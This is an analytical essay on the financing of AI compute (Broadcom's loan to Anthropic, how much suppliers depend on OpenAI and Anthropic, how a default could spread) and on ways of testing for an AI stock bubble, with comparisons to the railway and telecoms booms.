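The Broadcom loan is the most direct case. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic can use the loan only for the quarterly rent on Broadcom's equipment and never receives cash. Interest is 9% a year, and Broadcom adds it to the debt each quarter. If Anthropic paid $10bn of rent this way, it would owe $15.6bn after five years. The rate is 13% on notes issued while Anthropic is in breach of the agreement, and at that rate the same $10bn would grow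 to $19bn.

The 9% rate suggests that Broadcom is charging for the risk of the loan. The notes can also convert into shares, which makes them worth more to Broadcom than the interest alone. Dina (2026) reports in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* that Anthropic did not expect to issue any notes before its shares went on sale. The loan is therefore probably best seen as a reserve.

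The $42bn is a poor reserve for an emergency, though. If Anthropic missed certain payments, much of what it owes on the lease could fall due at once, and it could use only a limited part of the $42bn to pay. Google can also defer part of the funding it has offered if Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months misses a target, although Anthropic has met such targets so far. Amazon's $15bn arrives in steps of $5bn as new capacity comes into use, so late data centres would delay funding as well as sales.

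Amazon invested about $18bn in a stake in Anthropic that was worth $161bn at the November price, so the shares would have to fall by almost 90% before it lost any of that money. Its reported profits are more exposed, because it booked $62.9bn of gains on private investments in the first nine months of 2026, mostly from Anthropic, and a fall in the share price would turn some of those gains into losses.

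Nvidia has also invested in its customers' customers. Besides the $30bn for OpenAI, it bought $10bn of Anthropic's shares in November, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Both laboratories mostly rent Nvidia's chips from cloud companies, so the money reaches Nvidia indirectly. Nvidia also owns part of the cloud company CoreWeave and agreed in 2025 to buy capacity that CoreWeave can't sell, up to an initial $6.3bn. That agreement is more worrying than a share purchase because it makes Nvidia pay for the use of its own chips when other customers don't want them.

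### Two buyers

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up the signed contracts for AI compute and finds that the two laboratories account for nearly nine-tenths of the total value. The tally counts contracts at their maximum value, so it overstates what the two must pay. The suppliers' own accounts give a better measure of how much they depend on these two customers.

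| Supplier | Contracted future sales | From OpenAI | From Anthropic | Share from the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $664bn | about $300bn | none known | about 45% |
| Microsoft | $677bn | up to $250bn | up to $44.9bn | up to 44% |
| Amazon | estimated $450bn to $540bn | $138bn | $110bn | about half |
| CoreWeave | $132.5bn | up to $22.4bn | about $6.8bn | up to 22% |

*Oracle Surges 7% as AI Cloud Backlog Hits $664B* (Moadel, 2026) gives Oracle's total, and *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (Xinhua, 2026) gives Microsoft's. Microsoft's share is a maximum because OpenAI has already used part of its contract. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10bn in the September quarter, according to *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (dasTECHNO, 2026). If it had also paid that much in each of the previous three quarters, the two laboratories' share would still be about 38%.

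Amazon's row is the roughest. Its cloud division had $244bn of contracted sales at the end of 2025, before the laboratories signed most of their current contracts. The lower estimate adds only those contracts to the $244bn, and the higher one also assumes that sales contracted to other customers grew by 40%.

CoreWeave's low share is surprising because people often say it depends heavily on OpenAI. It may depend on the laboratories more than the table shows, because a large company that rents capacity from CoreWeave can pass it on to one of them. *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026) notes that CoreWeave's largest customer supplied 30% of its revenue in the September quarter, but CoreWeave doesn't name that customer in its filing.

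Zitron expects a "Silicon Valley Financial Crisis" because nearly every part of the industry relies on a few customers or investors. The table shows this dependence. But the definition of concentration risk he quotes, from a US credit union regulator, also requires that the possible loss be large enough to threaten the institution's health. The four suppliers differ greatly in how seriously their possible losses would threaten them.

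Microsoft could survive losing OpenAI. The $10bn from OpenAI was 11% of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter. Without it, and with no cut in costs, Microsoft's operating income would have fallen from $45.9bn to about $36bn. Oracle's contract with OpenAI is worth about $60bn a year, more than Oracle's total revenue in the year to May 2025. Zitron's argument is therefore much stronger for Oracle than for Microsoft.

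### A default, step by step

A laboratory in financial trouble would first spend its cash and sell shares at a lower price, so its existing shareholders would lose before anyone else. Anthropic can absorb larger losses this way than it could in the autumn, because its November share sales raised about $117.6bn before fees, about $27bn more than its original terms would have raised.

If a laboratory runs out of money and misses a payment, some creditors can deduct what they are owed from money they owe the laboratory. When Amazon's remaining loans to Anthropic fall due, for instance, Amazon may take repayment out of money it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements. This would leave less for creditors without such a right.

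The cloud company then loses sales it had counted on. Suppose it rents chips to the laboratory for $10bn a year on a five-year contract. A special-purpose vehicle bought the chips for $30bn, using $6bn from the cloud company and $24bn borrowed from lenders at 9% interest. Out of each year's $10bn, the vehicle pays the lenders $6.2bn and spends $1.5bn on running costs, which leaves $2.3bn for the cloud company.

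After two years the laboratory stops paying. The vehicle still owes $15.6bn, and what happens next depends on the rent that a new customer will pay:

| New rent | Left after running costs | Lenders' payment | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10bn | $8.5bn | $6.2bn | nobody but the laboratory's own investors loses |
| $8bn | $6.5bn | $6.2bn | the cloud company earns almost nothing |
| $6bn | $4.5bn | $6.2bn | the lenders take the chips and lose about $4.2bn |

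In the bottom row, the lenders lose about 27% of what the vehicle owes them. If another company has guaranteed the debt, as Broadcom has for most of the debt in the vehicle that serves Anthropic, the guarantor bears that loss instead. A fall in rent to $6bn is quite possible for two-year-old chips.

The damage can spread when lenders rent out or sell the chips cheaply. Other cloud companies whose contracts are about to expire then have to accept lower rents, and some can no longer pay their own lenders. Both groups stop ordering chips. Chip makers keep the money for the chips they have delivered but lose future sales. Broadcom expects AI chip revenue of about $115bn in its 2027 financial year and twice that in 2028, and Dina reports that Anthropic is on course to be its largest compute customer in 2027. Broadcom could lose orders, pay out on its guarantee and write down its loans and shares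 within a few months.

The chain stops early if the laboratory's customers move to a competitor that needs more machines, but not if customers everywhere are spending less.

Investors already treat these companies as linked. On 8 October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was near $50bn, rather than the circulating figure of about $70bn. According to Cape Fear Advisors, CoreWeave's shares fell 8% that day, Oracle's 6%, Broadcom's 5% and Nvidia's 3%. Much of the gap between the two revenue figures came from differences in how AI labs count sales through partners, so a misunderstanding about one private company was apparently enough to lower all four share prices.

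### Building from profits and building on credit

Microsoft's operations brought in $58bn of cash in the September quarter (杨, 2026, *微软 2027 财年 Q1 财报*). A company with that much cash coming in can waste a lot of money on data centres and still pay its debts. Its shareholders, rather than its lenders, would bear the loss through lower profits.

Oracle does not have that cushion. Its *free cash flow*, the cash from its operations minus its capital expenditure, was about −$13bn in the twelve months to November 2025, and it had more than $100bn of debt. In February 2026 it said it would raise $45bn to $50bn during the year, about half of it by selling shares and similar securities. Oracle is borrowing to build for OpenAI, which itself relies on investors, so the outside funders of both companies have to stay confident until OpenAI's revenue arrives.

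CoreWeave depends on credit even more. It planned capital expenditure of $37bn to $39bn for 2026, almost three times its expected revenue. In the third quarter it lost $709m after paying $846m of net interest, which was 23% of its $3.66bn revenue, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). Without the interest, it would have made a small profit.

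Customers have begun to provide some of the financing that would otherwise come from lenders. They paid CoreWeave $2.1bn in advance that quarter, more than its entire operating cash flow (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*). Such advances normally count as operating cash flow, so without them CoreWeave's operations would have used up cash. CoreWeave has also ruled out new unsecured debt for now (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*), so its new lenders will probably have a claim on particular chips or contracts. This protects them and leaves less for the older, unsecured lenders.

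The advances reverse circular financing, because the customer funds the supplier. They are good evidence of demand, since few companies pay early for something they don't need. But a customer that has prepaid also loses money if the cloud company fails.

Some of the lenders are hard to trace. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged the debt of the vehicle that leases chips to Anthropic. This is *private credit*, meaning loans from investment funds and insurers rather than from banks or the public bond market. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* lists the reported debt as $6bn and $25bn of senior notes and $4.5bn of junior notes. If the chips were worth only half the debt, the junior lenders would lose everything, and most of the remaining $13bn loss would fall on Broadcom. Apollo's insurance company, Athene, mentions the vehicle in its filings, so people saving for retirement may bear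 part of the risk.

The division between rich builders and borrowers is also becoming less clear. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that the hyperscalers will issue more than $305bn of AI-related bonds in 2026. That is over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. It also equals about two-fifths of the capital expenditure planned by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, although the Bank may count other companies too. These companies can afford the debt, but they now build partly with borrowed money, which most of them didn't do two years ago.

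### What the central banks think

The International Monetary Fund estimated in January 2026 that a moderate fall in AI share prices, together with tighter credit, would reduce world growth that year by 0.4 percentage points. The world economy would slow, but the damage would be smaller than in the 2008 financial crisis.

In the same month, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, found that private credit to AI-related companies had grown from almost nothing to more than $200bn and could reach $300bn to $600bn by 2030. Lenders were charging these companies about the same interest as they charged other borrowers, even though share prices implied extraordinary growth. Either the lenders were underestimating the risk or the shareholders were too hopeful. Both assessments predate most of the borrowing of 2026.

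More recently, in November, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey warned that AI investment could threaten financial stability if markets overvalue the returns or profits come late, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026).

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank is concerned that these financial links make trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others, especially now that interest rates are higher and many governments have less room to respond. Radar Digital's *BoE warns about AI debt and proposes reducing capital requirements* (2026) puts the potential exposure at more than $4tn, which is the amount of money involved and not a forecast of losses.

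The Bank also found that swings in AI share prices had so far spread little to other markets and that British banks were resilient. It announced lower capital requirements for those banks at the same time, which it is unlikely to have done if it expected AI losses to overwhelm them. But much of the newer lending comes from bond investors and private funds, whose losses are harder for a bank regulator to see.

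## What market prices can show about a bubble

The Bank of England's warning rests partly on the idea that investors may be paying too much for AI shares. Economists test for overpricing by comparing a share's price with an estimate of the cash the company will earn, or by looking for suspicious patterns in the price itself.

### Value, and Fama's objection

A share's *fundamental value* is the total of the cash that the company will earn for its owners, with each year's amount reduced because they have to wait for it and may never get it. If C₁, C₂ and so on are the free cash flows of future years and *r* is the yearly return that investors want, the value is

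F = C₁ / (1 + *r*) + C₂ / (1 + *r*)² + C₃ / (1 + *r*)³ + …

At a return of 10%, for example, $110 due in a year is worth $100 today. If the cash grows at a constant rate *g* forever, the sum simplifies to F = C₁ / (*r* − *g*). A *bubble* is the part of the price above fundamental value, or P − F.

Suppose a share will earn $9 next year, and that its earnings will grow by 3% a year. Investors who want a 12% return would value the share at $100. If the share sells for $150, the bubble is $50.

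Someone might knowingly pay the extra $50, hoping to resell the share for more. As Wang and Chen explain, such buyers must expect the bubble to grow at the return they want, so the $50 has to become $56 on average after a year. If there is a one-in-five chance that the bubble bursts and the $50 disappears, it must grow to $70 if it survives. The price of a share with this kind of bubble therefore rises faster and faster, and researchers use statistical tests to look for that pattern.

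The economist Eugene Fama objects that nobody can test whether a price is right without also testing a model of what the share should be worth. In the example, there is a bubble if investors want a 12% return, but not if they accept 9%, because the same cash is then worth $150. Nobody can directly observe the return investors want, so a gap between price and estimated value may come from a mistake in the market or in the model.

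Fama's objection is strongest against claims of moderate overpricing. If the share cost $500, investors would have to accept a return of 4.8%, less than the 5.02% that ten-year US government bonds paid in early December 2026. Otherwise, the company's cash would have to grow by more than 10% a year for ever, which would eventually make the company larger than the world economy. No reasonable model would support that price. The AI companies are harder to judge because some reasonable forecasts of their cash are several times higher than others.

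### Working back from Anthropic's price

In a *reverse valuation*, an analyst starts from a company's share price and calculates how much cash the company would have to generate to justify it, rather than forecasting the cash first. Lichtenberg reported in *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'* (2026) that Anthropic sold its shares at $83 in November 2026, which valued the company at $1.414tn.

Suppose that Anthropic has no cash to spare for its owners before 2030 and that its free cash flow grows by 3% a year after that. The price then has to grow at the return investors want for about 3.1 years, until the end of 2029, and the free cash flow needed in 2030 is

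C(2030) = P × (1 + *r*)^3.1 × (*r* − 0.03)

Dividing the result by the fraction of revenue that Anthropic keeps as free cash flow gives the revenue it needs.

| Return investors want | Free cash flow needed in 2030 | Revenue needed if Anthropic keeps 20% | If it keeps 30% | If it keeps 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $90bn | $449bn | $299bn | $224bn |
| 10% | $133bn | $665bn | $443bn | $333bn |
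| 12% | $181bn | $904bn | $603bn | $452bn |
| 15% | $262bn | $1.31tn | $872bn | $654bn |

In June, PitchBook estimated that a valuation of $965bn required 2030 revenue of $345bn to $450bn. It assumed a 12% return, 3% growth and a gross margin after compute of 40% to 50%, which would leave 30% to 35% of revenue as free cash flow. On the same assumptions, the November price requires 2030 revenue of $517bn to $603bn. The upper figure is 84% of Amazon's 2025 sales and more than twice the $284bn Anthropic would need to cover its 2030 compute bill with half its revenue.

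PitchBook's assumption about costs is generous, because keeping 30% of revenue on a 45% gross margin leaves only 15% for salaries, sales and taxes. Anthropic's costs other than compute were about 33% of revenue in the third quarter, although some of that was pay in shares, which uses no cash. If Anthropic cut those costs to 20% of revenue and paid a fifth of the remaining profit in tax, it would keep 20% of revenue, and at a 12% return it would need $904bn.

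The assumption of 3% growth, by contrast, makes the required revenue too high. A company that had increased its sales about ninefold in four years would be unlikely to slow to 3% the next year. If its free cash flow instead grew by 20% a year until 2035 and by 3% after that, the revenue needed in 2030 would fall from $603bn to $321bn, with the same 12% return and 30% kept. Changing one debatable assumption about the 2030s almost halves the requirement, which illustrates Fama's objection.

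Anthropic had about $250bn in cash after the share sales, or 18% of the company's value at $83 a share. If it could keep all of that, every revenue figure in the table would be 18% lower, but it will probably need some of the money for its compute bills before 2030.

In June, PitchBook put Anthropic's fair value at $550bn to $875bn in its base case and at $1.15tn to $1.65tn in its bull case, which assumes a gross margin of at least 55%. The November price of $1.414tn is near the middle of the bull range. But Anthropic's sales had grown faster than its price. The $965bn valuation was 20.5 times the run-rate revenue of late May, and the $1.414tn valuation was 17.5 times that of late October. The higher price therefore doesn't show that investors had become more reckless since June.

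Buyers at $83 therefore needed the company to earn revenue of roughly $320bn to $600bn in 2030, at a margin it had not yet reached, or had to accept a return well below 12%. The price is hard to justify but not absurd, and a reverse valuation can't show more than that.

### How a test for explosive prices works

The other kind of test needs no forecast of cash. It checks whether a price has been feeding on its own rise. The researcher fits this equation to a series of daily prices *x*:

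*x*(*t*) = μ + δ × *x*(*t* − 1) + terms for recent daily changes + *u*(*t*)

Here μ is a constant, *u*(*t*) is the day's random movement, and the terms for recent changes account for short-lived patterns. The important number is δ. If δ is 1, the price is a random walk, and today's price does not help predict the size of tomorrow's change. If δ is above 1, the expected rise grows with the price, and economists call the price *explosive*.

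A single regression over many years could miss a bubble, because the calm years before it and the crash after it would lower the estimate of δ. The researcher therefore estimates δ on a short stretch of prices, adds a day, estimates it again, and repeats this until the end of the data. Some versions of the test also vary the starting date, which makes it possible to detect several bubbles in one series.

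Each estimate gives a statistic, the number of days multiplied by (δ − 1). A random walk sometimes produces a positive statistic by chance, so the researcher simulates many random walks to find the *critical value*, the level that only a tenth of their statistics exceed.

Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, found that dividing the natural logarithm of the number of days by 10 gives a good approximation of this critical value. They use a threshold five times as high for the end of a bubble, because the statistic is usually much larger once a price has become explosive. The following numbers are invented:

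| Days in the regression | Estimated δ | Statistic | Threshold for a start | Threshold for an end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.999 | −0.3 | 0.57 | 2.85 |
| 400 | 1.001 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 3.00 |
| 500 | 1.007 | 3.5 | 0.62 | 3.11 |
| 600 | 1.008 | 4.8 | 0.64 | 3.20 |
| 700 | 1.003 | 2.1 | 0.66 | 3.28 |

The explosive period starts between days 400 and 500, when the statistic passes the threshold for a start, and ends between days 600 and 700. Sarkar and Wells count a start only if the statistic stays above that threshold for two months, and an end only if it stays below the threshold for an end for one month, to avoid reacting to brief jumps.

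### Which shares were explosive

Sarkar and Wells applied the test to the daily stock prices of 12 large companies from 2018 to 2026. Seven were the American technology companies known as the Magnificent Seven (Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Tesla). The others were the chip companies TSMC, Broadcom, ASML and Micron, and the software company Palantir.

Sarkar and Wells improve on earlier tests mainly by accounting for changes in volatility, the size of a price's usual swings. The standard test, published by Phillips, Wu and Yu in 2011, assumes constant volatility, so a few months of wild trading can look like a bubble. Sarkar and Wells scale their results by the average volatility up to each date and set their thresholds using simulated prices whose volatility changes. For 2022 to 2026, the standard test finds explosive prices in 11 of the 12 shares, and theirs finds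 them in six.

| Share | Explosive period |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | November 2023 to September 2024 |
| TSMC | from September 2025, still under way when the data end |
| Alphabet | from October 2025, still under way |
| Micron | from October 2025, still under way |
| Broadcom and Palantir | shorter episodes |

The dates are approximate, and elsewhere the paper gives Nvidia's episode as January to August 2024. The test also detects an episode at Tesla in 2020 and 2021, before the AI boom, but no explosive behavior in the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite between 2020 and 2026.

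Six of the 12 shares exceeded the threshold, which is more than luck would usually produce. A tenth of random walks exceed it, so about one false alarm would be normal, although technology shares tend to move together and false alarms could therefore come in groups. Sarkar and Wells also made a stricter check by calculating a 95% confidence interval for each share's δ. Only Micron's interval lay wholly above 1, so the evidence for the other five is suggestive at best.

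The test can also miss bubbles, especially recent ones. In simulations, it found 98% of bubbles that began a fifth of the way through the data, but only about 65% of those that began halfway through. The older test did worse in both cases.

A share price can rise explosively without the share being overpriced, because the company's prospects may be improving just as quickly. Nvidia's revenue, for example, more than doubled in the year to January 2024, when its bubble began according to the test. Its shares reached $147 two months after the bubble's supposed collapse in September 2024. By the autumn of 2026 the company was worth a record $5.7tn, and investors who had bought during the supposed bubble and kept their shares had made large gains.

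Even when the test correctly detects a bubble, it is a poor guide to when to sell. It dates the start of the 1990s internet bubble in the Nasdaq to April 1995, when the index was lower than at its lowest point after the crash, in October 2002.

If the test finds no explosive price growth, that also proves little. A share that always costs twice its value is overpriced, but its price need not grow explosively. The test also requires years of daily prices, so nobody can yet apply it to Anthropic, which has been listed only since November, or to OpenAI, which is still private.

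### Different verdicts for different layers

Wang and Chen propose combining such tests with other evidence. In their framework, an analyst would measure how far each company depends on AI, estimate its fundamental value, test its price for explosive behaviour, measure hype and sales of new shares, and check whether spending on data centres can pay for itself. The analyst would then place each layer of the industry in one of four classes, from *buildout* (heavy investment plausibly backed by cash) to *fragile bubble* (explosive prices, worsening profits and dependence on outside funding).

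One useful suggestion is to run the explosive-price test on the ratio of price to sales instead of the price alone. If Nvidia's price and sales both triple, the ratio stays flat and the test finds no explosive growth. If only the price triples, the ratio triples too, and a positive result is harder to dismiss.

Wang and Chen base their verdicts on company results, surveys and other research, without running these tests. They see bubble-like features in private model developers, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data-centre projects. They consider the leading chip makers better supported, but warn that customers may be ordering more chips than they need during the shortage.

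This seems to conflict with Sarkar and Wells, who found explosive prices mostly among chip makers. Both results could hold if the chip makers' prospects improved as fast as their prices, as Nvidia's apparently did, or if those companies have excellent profits and investors still pay too much for them. Testing the ratio of price to sales would help distinguish these cases, but neither study does so. The layers that worry Wang and Chen most consist largely of private companies, which have no daily prices to test.

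### The market fall of autumn 2026

Both studies date from the spring, before AI shares reached their peak. On 6 October, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, closed at a record 7,818.93 and the Nasdaq at 27,599.79, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026).

Institutional Investor's *The AI Trade Has Lost Its Mania* traces the trouble to early October, when several smaller data-centre companies, including Firmus Grid and AirTrunk, delayed or cancelled plans to sell shares. Investors moved their money first into chip makers and then into hyperscalers such as Amazon and Alphabet, which seemed safer, but eventually those shares fell too.

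The American midterm elections, in which voters backed limits on data centres, brought the first big drop. Shares rose the day after the vote, but on 5 November the S&P 500 fell 4.4%, its worst day since April 2025, as Stanciuc reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Nvidia fell 9.3% and AMD 17.3%, while Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet lost between 2% and 4%. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned a week later but has since returned.

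Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, during this period. The company raised $81.3bn, more than any other company has in an initial public offering. The shares opened at $111.50 and rose to $114.99 before closing at just over $97, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. They fell about 9% the next day, to around $88, still above the offer price.

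On the assumptions that gave $603bn at $83 a share, Anthropic would need about $835bn of revenue in 2030 to justify the first day's high, $705bn to justify the close and $640bn to justify the price a day later. Investors can't have learned enough in two days to change a sensible forecast for 2030 by almost $200bn. The price may have swung partly because Anthropic sold only about 980 million shares (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price*, 2026). That is about 6% of the company, so a fairly small group of eager buyers could set the price for all of it.

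The S&P 500 entered a *correction*, a fall of more than 10% from its peak, on Anthropic's second day of trading. The index dropped 3.6% that day, its seventh loss in a row. *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (Troise, 2026) reports that the following week was the market's best in more than a year. The index was still heading for its worst November since 2008, according to *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026), a report in The Korea Times.

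AI shares fell again on 4 December after news that OpenAI's revenue was almost 20% below its target. Nvidia lost 7.8% and Oracle reached its lowest price in more than three years, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

| Close | S&P 500, below its 6 October record | Nasdaq, below its 6 October record |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November | 5.9% | 11.9% |
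| 20 November | 11.5% | more than 17% |
| 27 November | 6.7% | 12.6% |
| 4 December | 6.7% | 12.4% |

By early December the S&P 500 had recovered from its correction, but the Nasdaq had not.

### What a fall can show

Some investors treated the fall as proof of a bubble. David Trainer of New Constructs, quoted in ABC News' *A 10% drop for the stock market is unnerving* (2026), said, "The bubble is popping and it has much further to go." The analyst Dan Ives described the selling as panic and compared it to the falls of March 2020 and April 2025.

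Fama's objection applies to falling prices as much as to high ones. A share can fall because investors expect less cash, because they want a higher return for the risk, or because a bubble is shrinking. Even a small rise in the return they want can lower the price substantially. In the example of the $100 share, raising that return from 12% to 13% lowers the value by 10%, with no change in the company's prospects. A rise of about 1.3 percentage points would explain the whole fall in the Nasdaq.

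Government interest rates don't explain it, because the yield on ten-year US bonds was lower on 4 December than at the October peak. But investors demanded higher returns for the particular risks of AI. Lichtenberg reports that SpaceX had to offer 8.3% on a $32bn debt sale, and according to Institutional Investor, borrowing costs rose even for Meta.

Newsday's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reported that company profits were "generally doing well" in early December. Healthy profits make it unlikely that AI companies' business had suddenly collapsed, but they are weak evidence against a bubble. In the reverse valuation of Anthropic at a 12% return, 92% of the company's value comes from cash it will earn after 2030. Investors could sharply lower their expectations for the 2030s without changing their forecast for 2027.

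Falling prices alongside strong profits can also support the bubble claim. Brad Conger, the chief investment officer of Hirtle & Co., told Institutional Investor that nothing fundamental had changed since October and that expectations had been too high. If that is right, the October prices were too high when investors paid them. Paul O'Brien, a trustee of Wyoming's public pension fund, saw no bubble yet because rents for old chips were still rising. Rising rents are evidence against overbuilding, but investors could still be overpaying.

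Prices might have risen and fallen like this without anyone making a mistake. Wang and Chen describe a model by Pástor and Veronesi (2009) in which investors gradually learn how productive a new technology is. At first the technology is a risk for only a few companies. As it spreads, its risks affect the whole economy, and investors can no longer avoid them by owning other shares. They then want a higher return, so prices fall even though the technology is succeeding.

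Comparing companies' share prices is more informative than following an index. On 4 December more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell, so investors were worried about AI rather than the economy in general. CoreWeave, which depends heavily on borrowing, was down 12% an hour before the close, more than Nvidia, AMD or Broadcom. On 5 November the hyperscalers had fallen much less than the chip makers. This is roughly what one would expect if investors feared that customers' revenue would come late, because heavy borrowers, unlike companies with large profits from other businesses, could not wait for it.

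A fall in share prices can also make a default more likely, whether or not the earlier prices were too high. Investors have largely stopped buying new shares in smaller AI cloud companies, according to Institutional Investor. OpenAI hopes to sell shares to the public in 2027 and expects to need about $193bn from 2028 to 2030. If investors are still reluctant to buy then, OpenAI may have to accept a much lower price for its shares or cut its orders for compute, even if its long-term forecasts are right.

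## How bubble claims about earlier technologies were judged

We won't have the revenue figures needed to settle the argument about AI for years, but we know how earlier technology booms turned out. We can ask which test a careful investor could have run during each one and whether it would have given the right answer.

### British railways in the 1840s

Between 1844 and 1847, the British Parliament authorised about 9,400 miles of new railway in a country that had about 2,400 miles. Investors hoped for dividends of 10% a year. In 1847 they put about £44m into construction, almost as much as the national government's budget.

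They could have worked out beforehand that the lines would disappoint them, according to the mathematician Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*. In late 1845, enthusiasts were implicitly expecting about £400m of railway investment by the end of 1850. A year later, even a cautious investor could count on £200m. Running costs took at least a third of revenue, so the railways needed

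required revenue = capital × dividend rate / (1 − cost share)

which comes to £30m a year on £200m of capital and £60m on £400m. In 1845 they had taken in £6m.

To estimate demand, railway promoters employed *traffic takers*, who counted the stagecoach passengers along a planned route and doubled the number. This had worked very well in the 1830s. The government taxed and licensed every coach, so anyone could have applied the same method to the whole country.

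Stagecoach passengers travelled about 358m miles in 1834. Twice that distance, at a fare of two old pence a mile (240 to the pound), would bring in about £6m a year. Freight earned a little over half as much as passengers, which adds about £3m. The total of £9m was far below the £30m investors needed. The traffic takers' forecasts for the new lines implied at least £24m, probably because they had counted the same coach passengers for several competing lines.

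The railways actually took in £14.4m in 1851. The method's estimate was far off, mainly because it assumed the economy would not grow, but the conclusion was still right because the gap was so large. In the test of Anthropic's commitments, by contrast, the $284bn the company needs in 2030 is well within the range of reasonable forecasts, so an error of 60% could change the conclusion.

Defenders of the railway boom said that traffic had "exceeded the most sanguine expectations". This was true of passenger numbers, which in 1846 were more than double the estimates on 13 established lines. But people made shorter trips than expected and often paid less per mile, so revenue only roughly matched the forecasts. Similarly, the number of tokens that AI models process can exceed expectations without revenue doing the same.

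Critics of the railway boom mostly overlooked the more important question of whether the finished lines would have enough customers. *The Times* and *The Economist* warned instead that the country could not afford to build so fast, and the politician James Morrison complained that railway profits would be too high.

*Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (Campbell, 2012) reports that shares in established railways rose 72% from January 1843 to August 1845, then fell 57% by the end of 1850. Railway revenue reached £109m by 1905, far above the £60m in the most optimistic expectations, so the investors of 1845 were right about the technology but wrong about the timing by about half a century.

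### Whether railway shares were mispriced

Odlyzko concludes that the market was irrational. Campbell tested this by comparing the established railways with 22 large companies in other industries, such as banking and canals, in each of 417 weeks. If investors were overpaying for railway shares, the railways' dividends should have been unusually low relative to their share prices, after allowing for each company's size and risk.

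Judged by dividend yield alone, the shares were overpriced in 80 of the weeks. But a low dividend yield is reasonable if the dividend is about to rise. When Campbell allowed for dividend growth over the following two years, the number of overpriced weeks fell to zero. When the allowance covered six years, the number was 41. Investors seem to have foreseen the good years just ahead but not the bad ones that followed, which Campbell calls myopic but rational.

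A weakness of the method is that it uses the dividends companies later paid as a substitute for what investors expected. The main comparison also leaves out the new lines, which had not yet paid dividends. Campbell checked those separately and found that they were cheaper than the established lines relative to invested capital.

There is less support for a different rational explanation, that railway shares fell because the spread of the technology had made its risks impossible to avoid, as in the model by Pástor and Veronesi. Campbell and Turner (2010) tested this in *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’* and found little evidence for it.

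Odlyzko's and Campbell's results are compatible, because share prices can be reasonable given the next two years' dividends even while the industry is building railway lines that will never pay 10%. If AI investors are similarly short-sighted, a share price that looks reasonable given 2027 profits is weak evidence about 2030.

Historians also disagree about whether the country gained from the boom. The popular view is that some investors lost their money but Britain got its railways. Odlyzko and the financial historians William Quinn and John Turner were less positive when Harford (2025) asked them about this for *Are bubbles good, actually?* One problem was that companies built the wrong lines. They planned for travel between distant cities, but the average journey was only 15 miles, and many of the branches and direct long-distance routes lost money.

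### Telecoms from 1996 to 2002

The telecoms boom is the closest precedent for the AI boom because companies built capacity to meet a demand forecast that anyone could have checked. The forecast was that internet traffic doubled every hundred days, or every three or four months in some versions. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* notes that Reed Hundt, a former head of the American telecoms regulator, repeated a version of it for 1999.

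*Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) presents the measurements its authors could find. The last column shows what the figures would have been if the popular claim had been true.

| December | Traffic on main US internet links, terabytes a month | If it had doubled every 100 days from 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500 to 4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000 to 8,000 | 236,000 |
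| 1999 | 10,000 to 16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000 to 35,000 | 37 million |

Internet traffic was roughly doubling each year, which is very fast by ordinary standards. The popular claim that it was growing much faster had once been true. Traffic grew about ninetyfold in the two years to December 1996, but people kept quoting that pace for years after it ended.

Simple arithmetic would have shown that internet traffic could not have doubled every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000. At that rate, each of 150 million American users would have ended the period receiving about 5 megabits a second, day and night, roughly 90 times what a dial-up modem could carry.

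Builders also mistakenly applied the internet's growth rate to the whole long-distance network. At the end of 1997, the internet used only about 10% of the network's capacity. The rest was used by telephone calls, which were growing by about 10% a year, and private business lines, which were growing by about 40%. Even with internet use doubling, total demand would have grown by only about a third the following year.

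Over the next four years, demand grew about fourfold and potential capacity about 500-fold. Companies laid five times as much fibre, and better equipment let each fibre carry about 100 times as much data. AI capacity can similarly grow faster than the number of chips, because each chip can produce more answers as models need less computation for each one.

Traffic was also a poor guide to revenue. Coffman and Odlyzko estimate that American internet links carried at least 13 times as much data as mobile phones in 2000, but mobile phones earned about twice as much money.

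Heavy use of a small link could also lead people to overestimate demand for a larger one. In May 1998 Britain's academic network doubled its capacity across the Atlantic and took the heavy use that followed as a sign that the old link had been holding demand back. But in the daily figures, traffic rose by less than a third, and average use of the link fell from nearly 60% of capacity to about 35%. AI customers competing for scarce chips today may likewise want somewhat more of them, but not necessarily several times more.

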